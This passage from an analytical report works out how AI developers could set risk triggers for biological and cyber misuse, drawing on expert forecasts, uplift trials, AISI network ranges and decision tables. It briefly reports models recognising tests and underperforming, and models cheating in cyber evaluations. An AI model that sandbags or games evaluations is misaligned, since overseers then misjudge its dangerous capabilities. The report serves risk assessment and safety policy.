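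They acknowledge two other simplifications, both of which probably make the estimate too low. They give no probability to routes to harm that the risk model leaves out, and their ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, not the rare one that does far more damage. They recommend modelling such extremes separately. A developer would have to do that before trusting the total for biological attacks, because a few cases could account for most of the expected deaths.

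### How to ask experts

When data are scarce, most of the numbers come from people's judgement. Structured expert elicitation collects those judgements so that the loudest or most senior person does not decide the answer. In the IDEA protocol, which Murray and colleagues use, experts make their estimates alone, discuss them as a group, and then revise them privately. The organisers combine the revised estimates.

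For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Considering the extremes reduces overconfidence. The organisers also give the experts past frequencies and practice questions, and bring in people with good forecasting records to challenge the experts' reasoning.

Applying the method to a single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the relevant danger. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method, nine cybersecurity experts assessed how much AI would help in one scenario. The researchers also experimented with using language models to produce estimates on a larger scale, and one human expert checked those estimates for implausible values.

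To get varied answers, the team gave the language model five invented professional backgrounds. Its estimates followed the same trend as those of one of two human groups, and they stayed consistent when the team switched between two similar benchmarks. But consistent estimates can still be wrong, and because all five profiles come from a model with the same training, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people. A developer could reasonably use such estimates to find out which quantities matter most, then have its experts focus on those.

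### Bayesian networks for cyber thresholds

A developer gets evidence gradually over several months, such as a benchmark score, a report of a real attack, or a test of a new safeguard. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining this evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. When new evidence changes one probability, the analyst can recalculate the others.

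In a simple invented example, a Bayesian network has only three events: a model passes a test, it can break into a company's computer systems without help, and a serious attack follows within a year. Before the test, the developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model has this ability. Capable models pass the test 90 per cent of the time and incapable ones 10 per cent. The yearly probability of an attack is 2 per cent if the model is capable and 0.2 per cent if it is not.

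Before the test, the probability of an attack is 0.56 per cent (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.2). If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability rises to 69 per cent, because 18 of every 26 models that pass would have it, and the probability of an attack rises to about 1.4 per cent. If the model fails, the probability of an attack falls to about 0.25 per cent. The developer can calculate these figures before testing, to see whether either result would move the risk across its trigger.

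Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that companies' cyber thresholds are rarely based on specific accounts of who would attack whom. The AI company Magic is a partial exception in their survey. One of its conditions is that a talented computer-science undergraduate, using the model, three months and $1 million of computing, would have "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. An analyst could put the attacker, the time and the budget into a network, but would still have to choose a number for "substantial".

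The Berkeley team illustrates the approach with phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords or money, but does not propose a definite threshold. Phishing suits the approach because it happens constantly. The team also describes how quickly evidence about cyberattacks can change. In early 2025 a criminal with limited skills used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group was using AI to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. A network gives developers a clear way to add such cases as they occur. For harms that have never occurred, most of its probabilities would still come from experts.

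### What forecasters expect from biological risk

The most direct published estimates of p for biological harm come from a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-seven of the experts had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

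It asked them to estimate the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026, and under different safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's yearly probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
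| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar. Subtracting the first row from the next two gives estimates for p of 1.2 and 0.95 percentage points. These estimates are rough, because the difference between two medians is not always the median of the differences. They also describe AI in general rather than one company's model.

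In the last two rows, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 added points, so r is about 0.9. No developer could attribute that whole effect to its own classifiers, because the scenario combines protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) with a ban on releasing the most capable models for anyone to download and legal duties on companies that sell genetic material.

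Even so, the size of the estimates matters. For an attack that kills 100,000 people, the $200 million package breaks even when p is 0.02 per cent a year. If a developer's model accounted for only a twentieth of the 0.95 percentage points, its p would be about 0.05 per cent, still more than twice the break-even probability.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reached a figure of the same order of magnitude, but from historical cases and expert judgement. Its author concluded that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. This assumes that AI enables another 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that a study of simulated attack planning also finds a significant effect. The author estimates the harm at about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies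 around two million deaths in an average epidemic. The author stresses that all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

Most participants in the survey did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. But participants who imagined a model passing that test may also have imagined it having many other abilities that o3 lacked, so the result does not establish that the risk for 2028 is now 1.5 per cent. A developer that uses such a forecast should check both its model's score and whether the model has the broader ability the experts had in mind.

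The error bars on the institute's published chart show how precisely the survey measured the median, not how much the experts disagreed, so a reader could easily mistake narrow bars for agreement. A later survey by the same institute gives a better idea of the disagreement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a slightly broader event: a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

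The median was again 0.3 per cent, although o3 had passed the virology test months earlier. A quarter of the forecasters put the probability at or below 0.005 per cent (1 in 20,000), and a quarter put it at or above 1 per cent. Those two figures differ by a factor of 200, and the break-even probability of 0.02 per cent lies between them. Forecasters in the lowest quarter would not adopt the package even if they attributed the entire risk to AI.

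### The laboratory trial and its null result

The later survey accompanied an experiment that tested one part of this chain directly. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. It supplied the materials but few instructions. It randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from mid-2025, some of which had their biological safeguards switched off.

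In the internet-only group, 6.6 per cent of participants (about five people) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent (about four people) in the group with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and could hardly have been with so few people completing the tasks.

Active Site's researchers also pooled results across the tasks, which gave them more successes to analyse. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI reducing a novice's chance of success and with AI more than doubling it.

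That range is too wide to settle the running example. Suppose, for illustration, that the uplift applies to stages 1 and 2 and the number of attempts stays the same.

| Uplift at each of the two stages | Yearly probability of an attack | Added probability, p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times | 0.11% | −0.09 points |
| 1.4 times | 0.39% | 0.19 points |
| 2.62 times | 1.4% | 1.2 points |

The middle estimate is below the 0.29 per cent trigger, and the upper estimate is four times the trigger. Uplift multiplies from stage to stage, so modest uncertainty about each task becomes large uncertainty about p.

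The result surprised the forecasters, whose median prediction had been 12 per cent success without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent, and superforecasters were closest, at 8 and 16 per cent. The samples were small, but the difference is a reason to include people with good forecasting records on any panel that estimates p. People who know a laboratory procedure well may find it hard to imagine how beginners fail at it.

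Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the probability of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This small change seems about right, because the trial measured only one of several barriers.

It would be a mistake to apply the null result to a model released in late 2026, because the trial tested models from the summer of 2025 and newer ones do better on related tests. Anterola and colleagues report that scores on the virology troubleshooting test rose from about 41 per cent for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to about 52 per cent for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, against a human expert baseline of about 22 per cent. Benchmark scores don't always predict performance in the laboratory, as the trial suggests, but the increase is a reason to repeat the experiment rather than assume the result still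 holds.

The forecasters expected gradual change. They predicted that 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. When they assumed instead that 25 per cent would succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat and 5 per cent without it, their median probability of an outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubled their estimate of the total risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

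The trial also studied only novices. A model may raise a trained team's chances of success much more than a novice's, or much less, so a developer needs a separate estimate of p for each type of attacker, as it does for r.

### Why the biological evidence does not yet support a common floor

Anterola and colleagues applied the SaferAI method to cyber and biological misuse, hoping to derive a minimum trigger for all developers. They produced one for cyberattacks but concluded that the evidence was too limited to do so for biology, where they gave no figures for the number of attempts or the deaths per attack.

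Their main reason is that analysts can correct a cyber model against observed breaches, losses and tests on simulated networks. Sophisticated modern biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people would die. Experts can still estimate these figures and give ranges, but they have no outcomes to check the estimates against.

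The available tests don't provide a reliable estimate of how much a model adds to the probability of harm. Models already score near the maximum on written questions about planning, so these questions can no longer distinguish a more dangerous model from a less dangerous one. Models still score below the maximum on tests of practical troubleshooting, but those tests cover only part of the process. Anthropic's uplift trials with experts come closest to covering all of it, but other researchers cannot repeat them. The trials are also small, and their results have risen and fallen between models by amounts that could be due to chance. Some recent models may also detect that they are being tested and perform below their ability.

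A strong result in one area, such as planning, may therefore barely change an attacker's overall chance of success if the attacker still lacks hands-on skill or equipment. Anterola and colleagues warn against relying on those remaining barriers for long, because specialised biological software and automated laboratories are weakening them. An attacker may also have several ways round a barrier, so a risk model that treats each barrier as a single obstacle will understate the risk.

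They would like to set a floor by having experts estimate a model's uplift at each of the difficult stages and combining the estimates in a simulation. The trigger would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated uplift exceeded a ratio fixed in advance, such as a doubling. Taken literally, this rule would require only a one in ten chance of a doubling. The rule is cautious because greater uncertainty would usually make a developer act sooner, and a developer could not avoid the trigger by testing less.

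The probability of harm that a given ratio adds also depends on how many attempts people make and how often they succeed without AI. In the running example, 20 people make two attempts a year between them, and 0.1 per cent of attempts succeed without AI. A model that doubled that success rate would add 0.2 points to the yearly risk, which is below the trigger for the $200 million package. With 200 such people, the same doubling would add about 2 points, and the package would be worth several times its cost. Better laboratory trials can narrow the estimate of uplift, but they can't measure how many people would try. Developers will need help estimating that number from governments, which know more about who has tried before.

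## Turning the break-even probability into a test result that triggers action

Developers observe test results, never p itself. For example, they might see that a model completed 2 of 10 simulated attacks, or that volunteers wrote better laboratory protocols with its help. To use the break-even probability, a developer has to estimate from the result how likely the model is to be dangerous, then decide whether that is likely enough to justify the mitigation.

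### The rule for an imperfect test

Assume the danger depends on one capability, such as guiding a novice through making a virus. Let q be the probability, given the test result, that the model has this capability. In this section, p is the added probability of an attack if the model has it, and a model without it adds nothing. The developer's estimate of the added probability is then q × p, so it should adopt the mitigation when q × p exceeds p*, or

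q > p* / p

In the running example, p* is 0.29 per cent a year. If a capable model would add 2 per cent a year, the developer should adopt the $200 million package once q exceeds about 14 per cent. If a model without the capability would still add 0.1 per cent, a q of about 10 per cent would be enough. If p were below p*, the package would not be worth its cost even if the developer were certain that the model had the capability.

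The developer can find q as in the Bayesian network example, from a prior (its estimate before the test) and the test's two error rates. Say the prior is 10 per cent, capable models test positive 80 per cent of the time, and other models do so 10 per cent of the time. This is how 1,000 such models would turn out:

| Result | Capable models | Other models | q | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 90 | 47% | Adopt the package |
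| Negative | 20 | 810 | 2.4% | Do not adopt |

More than half of the positive results are false alarms, yet q is still over three times the level that justifies the package.

### Choosing the score

Most tests produce a score, and the developer has to choose the score that counts as positive. With a prior of 10 per cent, the odds that the model is capable start at 1 to 9, and the package becomes worthwhile at odds of 1 to 6. The developer should therefore act on any score that is at least 1.5 times as likely to come from a capable model as from another one. In general, the ratio has to exceed

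[p* / (p − p*)] × [(1 − prior) / prior]

The invented scores below have the same error rates as the test above if 60 is the lowest positive score.

| Score | Share of capable models | Share of other models | Ratio | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 5% | 60% | 0.08 | 0.9% |
| 40 to 59 | 15% | 30% | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 60 to 79 | 40% | 8% | 5 | 36% |
| 80 or more | 40% | 2% | 20 | 69% |

For a loss of $100 billion, the trigger is a score of 60. If the loss were $300 billion, the required q would fall to 4.8 per cent and the trigger to 40. A developer that reuses a test for a more destructive type of attack should therefore lower the trigger score.

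The middle columns are the hardest to estimate. The figures for capable models depend largely on expert judgement, because a developer has few or no models known to be dangerous that it can test. It can estimate the figures for other models by testing old ones that people have used for years without serious harm.

### What the test is worth

Without the test, the developer would not adopt the package, because 10 per cent is below the break-even probability of 14 per cent. The expected harm would be 10 per cent × 2 per cent × $100 billion, or $200 million a year. With the test, the developer would adopt the package after a positive result, which it would get 17 per cent of the time.

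| | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected spending on the package | None | $34 million |
| Harm that gets past the package | None | $48 million |
| Harm from capable models without the package | $200 million | $40 million |
| Total expected cost per year | $200 million | $122 million |

The test therefore justifies spending up to $78 million a year, including the cost of any delay it causes. A perfect test would be worth $120 million, so no test could justify spending more than that.

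The test is worth running only if the prior is between about 2 and 43 per cent. Below that range, even a positive result would leave q under 14 per cent, and above it, even a negative result would leave q over 14 per cent. These two limits are the equivalents of Pauker and Kassirer's two medical thresholds.

### Acting before proof

If the developer adopts the package for a harmless model, it wastes $200 million a year. If it doesn't adopt the package for a capable model, it saves $200 million but fails to prevent $1.4 billion in harm, a net loss of $1.2 billion. A miss therefore costs six times as much as a false alarm, so the developer should adopt the package once the odds that the model is capable reach 1 to 6.

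A developer that waited until it was 95 per cent sure before acting would be treating a false alarm as 19 times as costly as a miss. In the example, it would ignore the positive result and lose the $78 million that the test could have saved.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted on evidence short of proof. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protection for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make biological or chemical weapons. Later that year, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its High level for biology while saying it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had done so, as Anterola and colleagues report. Neither company published a q, so nobody can check whether either acted at the right point. "Cannot rule out" could mean a q of 40 per cent, or it could mean 5 per cent, which would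 be the right trigger if a miss were 19 times as harmful as a false alarm.

OpenAI also acted before it had proof, pausing Astra in August 2026 on preliminary evidence, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that tests in December by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, supported OpenAI's later finding that the model was at the Critical level. But the pause would have been defensible even if Astra had turned out to be harmless, because at a trigger of 1 in 7, six out of seven models that only just reach it will be false alarms.

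A developer that activates safeguards as a precaution should also say at the time which test results would let it remove them. Anthropic kept the lower biological threshold in force for its later models, and in April 2026 it wrote of that threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". If testers can't agree on what the capability is, no result can lower q enough for the developer to lift the safeguards.

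### Releases that cannot be undone

The 14 per cent trigger depends on the developer being able to correct a mistake. Suppose the developer will know for certain within a year whether the model is dangerous. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can then add the package, so a miss costs $1.2 billion. If it publishes the model's weights, the files that anyone can use to run a copy, it cannot recall them. If these copies stay useful to attackers for five years, a miss costs $6 billion, while waiting a year to publish a harmless model still costs $200 million. The trigger falls to $200 million / $6.2 billion, or about 3.2 per cent.

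| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | $200 million | $200 million |
| Cost of a miss | $1.2 billion | $6 billion |
| Trigger for q | 14% | 3.2% |
| Decision with no test (q = 10%) | Release without the package | Hold back |
| Decision after a negative test (q = 2.4%) | Release without the package | Publish |

For the hosted model, the developer can skip the test if it costs too much. For published weights, it needs a negative result first.

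Testers may have very little time to produce a result that triggers action. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes British and American government tests of the model's hacking ability. If the testers had found something alarming on the first day, Moonshot would have had eleven days to act on it.

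OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among the criteria for deciding which dangers to track. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. Safeguards during development make sense if a model can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

### Safeguards that take time to build

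A developer that starts building a safeguard only when a model crosses the line will be without that safeguard until the work is finished. In August 2026 OpenAI had to move research involving Astra into more secure computing environments. The move took substantial engineering, and a significant number of tasks stayed paused until they had been moved, according to Help Net Security. In November OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. When the cheaper safeguard isn't ready, delay is often the only mitigation left, which makes C much higher.

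The trigger for starting work should therefore use the probability that a model will have the capability by the time the safeguard is ready. Suppose q is 5 per cent today, but the developer expects it to be 20 per cent for its next model, due in six months. If the safeguard takes six months to build, the developer should start building it now but can wait to switch it on.

If capability grows at a steady rate, the developer can convert the time needed to prepare a safeguard into a test score that triggers the work. AISI measures the length, in human working time, of the cyber tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the danger begins at 20-hour tasks and the safeguard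 takes six months to prepare, an eight-month doubling time means the developer should start when its models can do 12-hour tasks. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it should start at about eight hours. Two models released in April 2026 then beat the faster trend, so even eight hours could have been too late.

### Anthropic's uplift scores

Anthropic has tested how much its models help with biological weapons by comparing people who had the model with people who had only the internet. Anterola and colleagues report that in these "expert uplift trials", people scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as people without a model. Anthropic had set a threshold of 2 in advance.

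Other accounts give a cutoff of 5, but it appears to belong to a different trial, in which Anthropic asked people to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. That trial tested the lower threshold, which covers help to novices. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable at that level but could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it activated the safeguards. The figures of 1.82 and 1.97 come from trials of protocol writing and are more relevant to the higher threshold, which covers help to experts.

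The threshold of 5 times the control group's score may have been impossible to reach. The control group scored 25 per cent, so unless the scale went above 100 per cent, nobody could have scored more than four times as high. Anyone who sets a threshold as a ratio should first check that the control group's score is low enough for the threshold to be reachable.

The score of 1.97 is just below the line of 2, but the trials were small and came without confidence intervals. If the standard error were 0.3 (an invented figure), the 95 per cent interval would run from about 1.4 to 2.6, and a model with a true uplift of 2.2 would score below 2 about a quarter of the time. Scores of 1.97 and 2.03 should therefore lead to almost the same q, and it makes little sense to let one model through and stop the other.

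Since misses do so much harm, a better rule would be to act unless the trial shows that uplift is below 2. With a standard error of 0.3, a model would need a score below about 1.5 to pass at 95 per cent confidence, so both of Anthropic's results would trigger action. If Anthropic recruited four times as many people, the standard error would halve and the passing score would rise to about 1.75. With a fixed line, a model could pass just because a small trial happened to come out low.

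### The 32-step network range

In cybersecurity, testers can watch a model attempt a whole attack. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues cite a later evaluation in which it succeeded in 6 of 10.

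The intervals in this table use the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to find which true success rates are compatible with the results of a small number of trials. Every model except GPT-4o had a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions | 95% interval for the completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7, with 10 million tokens | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
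| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 11 | 0 of 5 | 0 to 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | About 11 | 0 of 5 | 0 to 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | 7 to 65%, later 26 to 88% |

Anterola and colleagues list 15 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex, but according to AISI only five attempts by each model used the full budget. They also say that the 2025 and 2026 models with no completions have a success rate below 5 per cent, but there are too few attempts to establish that. A model with a one-in-five chance of completing the range would still fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

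They propose a minimum trigger for all developers based on this range. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed all 32 steps at a rate distinguishable from zero, with the budget, the software around the model and the number of attempts fixed in advance. They prefer this to a specific rate such as 5 per cent because no model completed all the steps before 2026, and a developer would find it harder to dispute a change from no completions to some. The trigger would have applied to both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, while Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks and so required nothing for Mythos Preview.

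To avoid relying on "a single noisy draw", Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval to be above zero. This rule is the same as "any completion at all" and adds no protection, because one success always puts the lower end above zero. The lower end is 0.25 per cent for 1 success in 10 and 0.025 per cent for 1 in 100.

That rule is reasonable if a single genuine completion is enough to worry about, since it shows that the model can do the task. But a model with a true completion rate of 1 per cent would trigger the rule in about one test out of ten. To prevent this, a regulator has to choose a completion rate that matters and require the lower end of the interval to exceed it.

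| Lower end must exceed | Attempts | Completions needed | Chance of triggering if the true rate is 1% | If it is 5% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (the proposal) | 10 | 1 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 2% | 10 | 2 | 0.4% | 9% | 62% |
| 5% | 10 | 3 | 0.01% | 1% | 32% |
| 2% | 30 | 3 | 0.3% | 19% | 96% |
| 5% | 30 | 5 | Under 0.01% | 2% | 74% |

With only ten attempts, a stricter rule mostly reduces false alarms by increasing misses. Requiring three completions would let through two thirds of the models that succeed one time in five, which is too many when a miss is worse than a false alarm. With 30 attempts and a 2 per cent rate, the regulator gets fewer false alarms and fewer misses than under the proposal. The extra attempts cost little. One recent model's median attempt on a harder AISI range cost $168, so 20 more at that price would cost about $3,400.

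A developer could also put temporary safeguards in place after the first completion and keep them until it has finished all 30 attempts. It should set the number of attempts beforehand, because someone who can stop testing whenever the result suits them can influence the outcome. AISI has released a tool that keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops once the estimate is precise enough, but a developer would need to adjust the interval to account for stopping early.

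### How testing problems change the error rates

More attempts reduce only random error. A small budget, a faulty setup or a model that recognises the test affects every attempt in the same way. A developer can account for these problems by adjusting the test's error rates. The figures below are invented, with the prior still at 10 per cent and the required q at 14.3 per cent.

| Test | Capable models that test positive | Other models that test positive | q after a positive | q after a negative | Value per year |
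|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% | $78 million |
| Budget too small | 50% | 10% | 36% | 5.8% | $42 million |
| Some capable models recognise the test and underperform | 56% | 10% | 38% | 5.2% | $49 million |
| Cheating or setup errors | 80% | 25% | 26% | 2.9% | $51 million |
| Nearly saturated | 99% | 70% | 13.6% | 0.4% | None |

A model with more tokens can try more approaches, so a test with a low token limit misses capable models. On AISI's range, Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59 per cent when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. They therefore make the budget part of their trigger. A fixed budget makes results comparable, but 100 million tokens would cost only about $230 at the same token price as the $168 attempts, and a serious attacker can afford far more. A developer should test at several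 budgets and estimate the success rate at the budget its attackers could afford.

In the table, a negative result from the low-budget test leaves q at 5.8 per cent. That is below the trigger if the loss is $100 billion, so the developer would not have to adopt the package. If the loss were $300 billion, the trigger would be 4.8 per cent, and the developer would have to adopt the package even after a negative result.

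The test in the last row is saturated, meaning that most harmless models pass it too. Even a positive result leaves q just under the trigger, so the test can't change the decision.

AISI built harder ranges after April 2026 because models were becoming too capable for The Last Ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least 74 per cent under the same conditions.

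Zero Energy therefore went from impossible to saturated in one generation of models, and a trigger based on the first completion would have given no time to prepare. Developers can get more warning from a test with several levels of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on the security company's own challenges rose from 14 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent with GPT-6 Astra at the easiest level, and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard challenges. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, so the test can still measure further improvement.

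OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, has no pass mark for models to reach, but it has other problems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Such gains could make a model much more dangerous without changing its perplexity, so the other evaluations in OpenAI's proposal would have to catch them.

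**Cheating and setup errors.** AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer through a flaw in the test may look able to carry out an attack when it isn't, so testers need to read the record of each success. In Zero Energy, a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI says this amounted to starting from a position of "assumed compromise". The result is good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside.

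AISI also switched off the models' safeguards and had nobody defending the network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both choices are appropriate for estimating q, which concerns what the model is able to do, but would be wrong for estimating p, because real attackers face defenders. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models behaved in ways it had not seen before and could probably do more. This is true of the models' skill, but the results overstate the chance of success against a well-protected company because nobody was defending the network.

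If 30 per cent of capable models recognise a test and underperform, a test that would otherwise catch 80 per cent of capable models catches 56 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 may have done this in its uplift trial, where Anthropic judged it slightly less helpful than its predecessor, though Anterola and colleagues note that the dip could also be chance.

OpenAI has advised developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress if this happens too often, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. One way to choose such a threshold is to use the break-even rule. With a 10 per cent prior and a $300 billion loss, a negative result clears the model only while q stays below 4.8 per cent. The original test meets that condition as long as no more than about a quarter of capable models recognise it and underperform.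 If more do, the developer needs a test that is harder to recognise, or it should adopt the package whatever the result.

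## Checking published triggers by working backwards

Developers rarely explain their triggers, but an outsider can work out what a developer would have to believe for a trigger to be right. The break-even rule links the added probability, the loss, and the mitigation's cost and effect. Anyone who has three of these can calculate the fourth and judge whether it is credible.

### The procedure

Start with the trigger and the mitigation that it requires. Estimate C and r for that mitigation, over the same period as the harm. If the trigger is a probability, the implied loss is

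L = C / (r × p)

If the trigger is a size of harm, the implied probability is C / (r × L), as before. A reader can then compare the result with evidence from outside the framework, such as forecasts or records of past losses.

Suppose a developer promises to adopt the $200 million package once a model adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a biological attack. This trigger implies a loss per attack of $200 million / (0.7 × 0.01), or about $29 billion, equivalent to roughly 2,000 deaths at $14.2 million each. If the developer defines the harm as an attack that kills 100,000 people, the loss is $1.42 trillion and the trigger is about fifty times too high. To defend the trigger, the developer would have to argue that the package costs $10 billion a year or stops only 1.4 per cent of attacks.

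Estimates of C and r will usually be rough, but that matters little when the answer is wrong by a factor of fifty. It also helps to check both sides of the trigger. A developer that acts only once the trigger is reached must believe the mitigation is worth its cost there but not just below it, and the second belief is often harder to defend.

### A harm estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues published both a trigger and an estimate of harm, so their proposal is a good test of the procedure. Their lowest trigger for cyberattacks is any full completion of AISI's 32-step network range. They estimate the harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts a year by the share that succeed and by the loss per success.

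Anterola and colleagues start from a world without AI, where cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year. That figure comes from a survey of 27 earlier estimates and has a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, but most losses are never reported to the police. They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, then estimate how many extra attempts people would make if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

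| Type of attack | Extra attempts per year | Share that succeed | Loss per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password theft by phishing | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
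| Ransomware against large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four types of elite attack | About 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

The first four rows, which cover common attackers, add up to $49.65 billion, or 73 per cent of the total. More advanced attackers account for the other $18.25 billion.

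These figures don't subtract the harm that defenders could prevent by using AI themselves. If defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm from common attackers, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if it cancelled all of it, to $18.25 billion. Anterola and colleagues consider defensive AI most mature against common attacks, but they describe this as their own judgement.

They compare the total with $1 billion, the property-damage figure in California's SB 53. To stay below that figure, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what they would have with public access ($1 billion / $67.9 billion). The target is 7.4 per cent if cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, and 0.74 per cent if it costs $1 trillion.

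### Weak points in the cyber estimate

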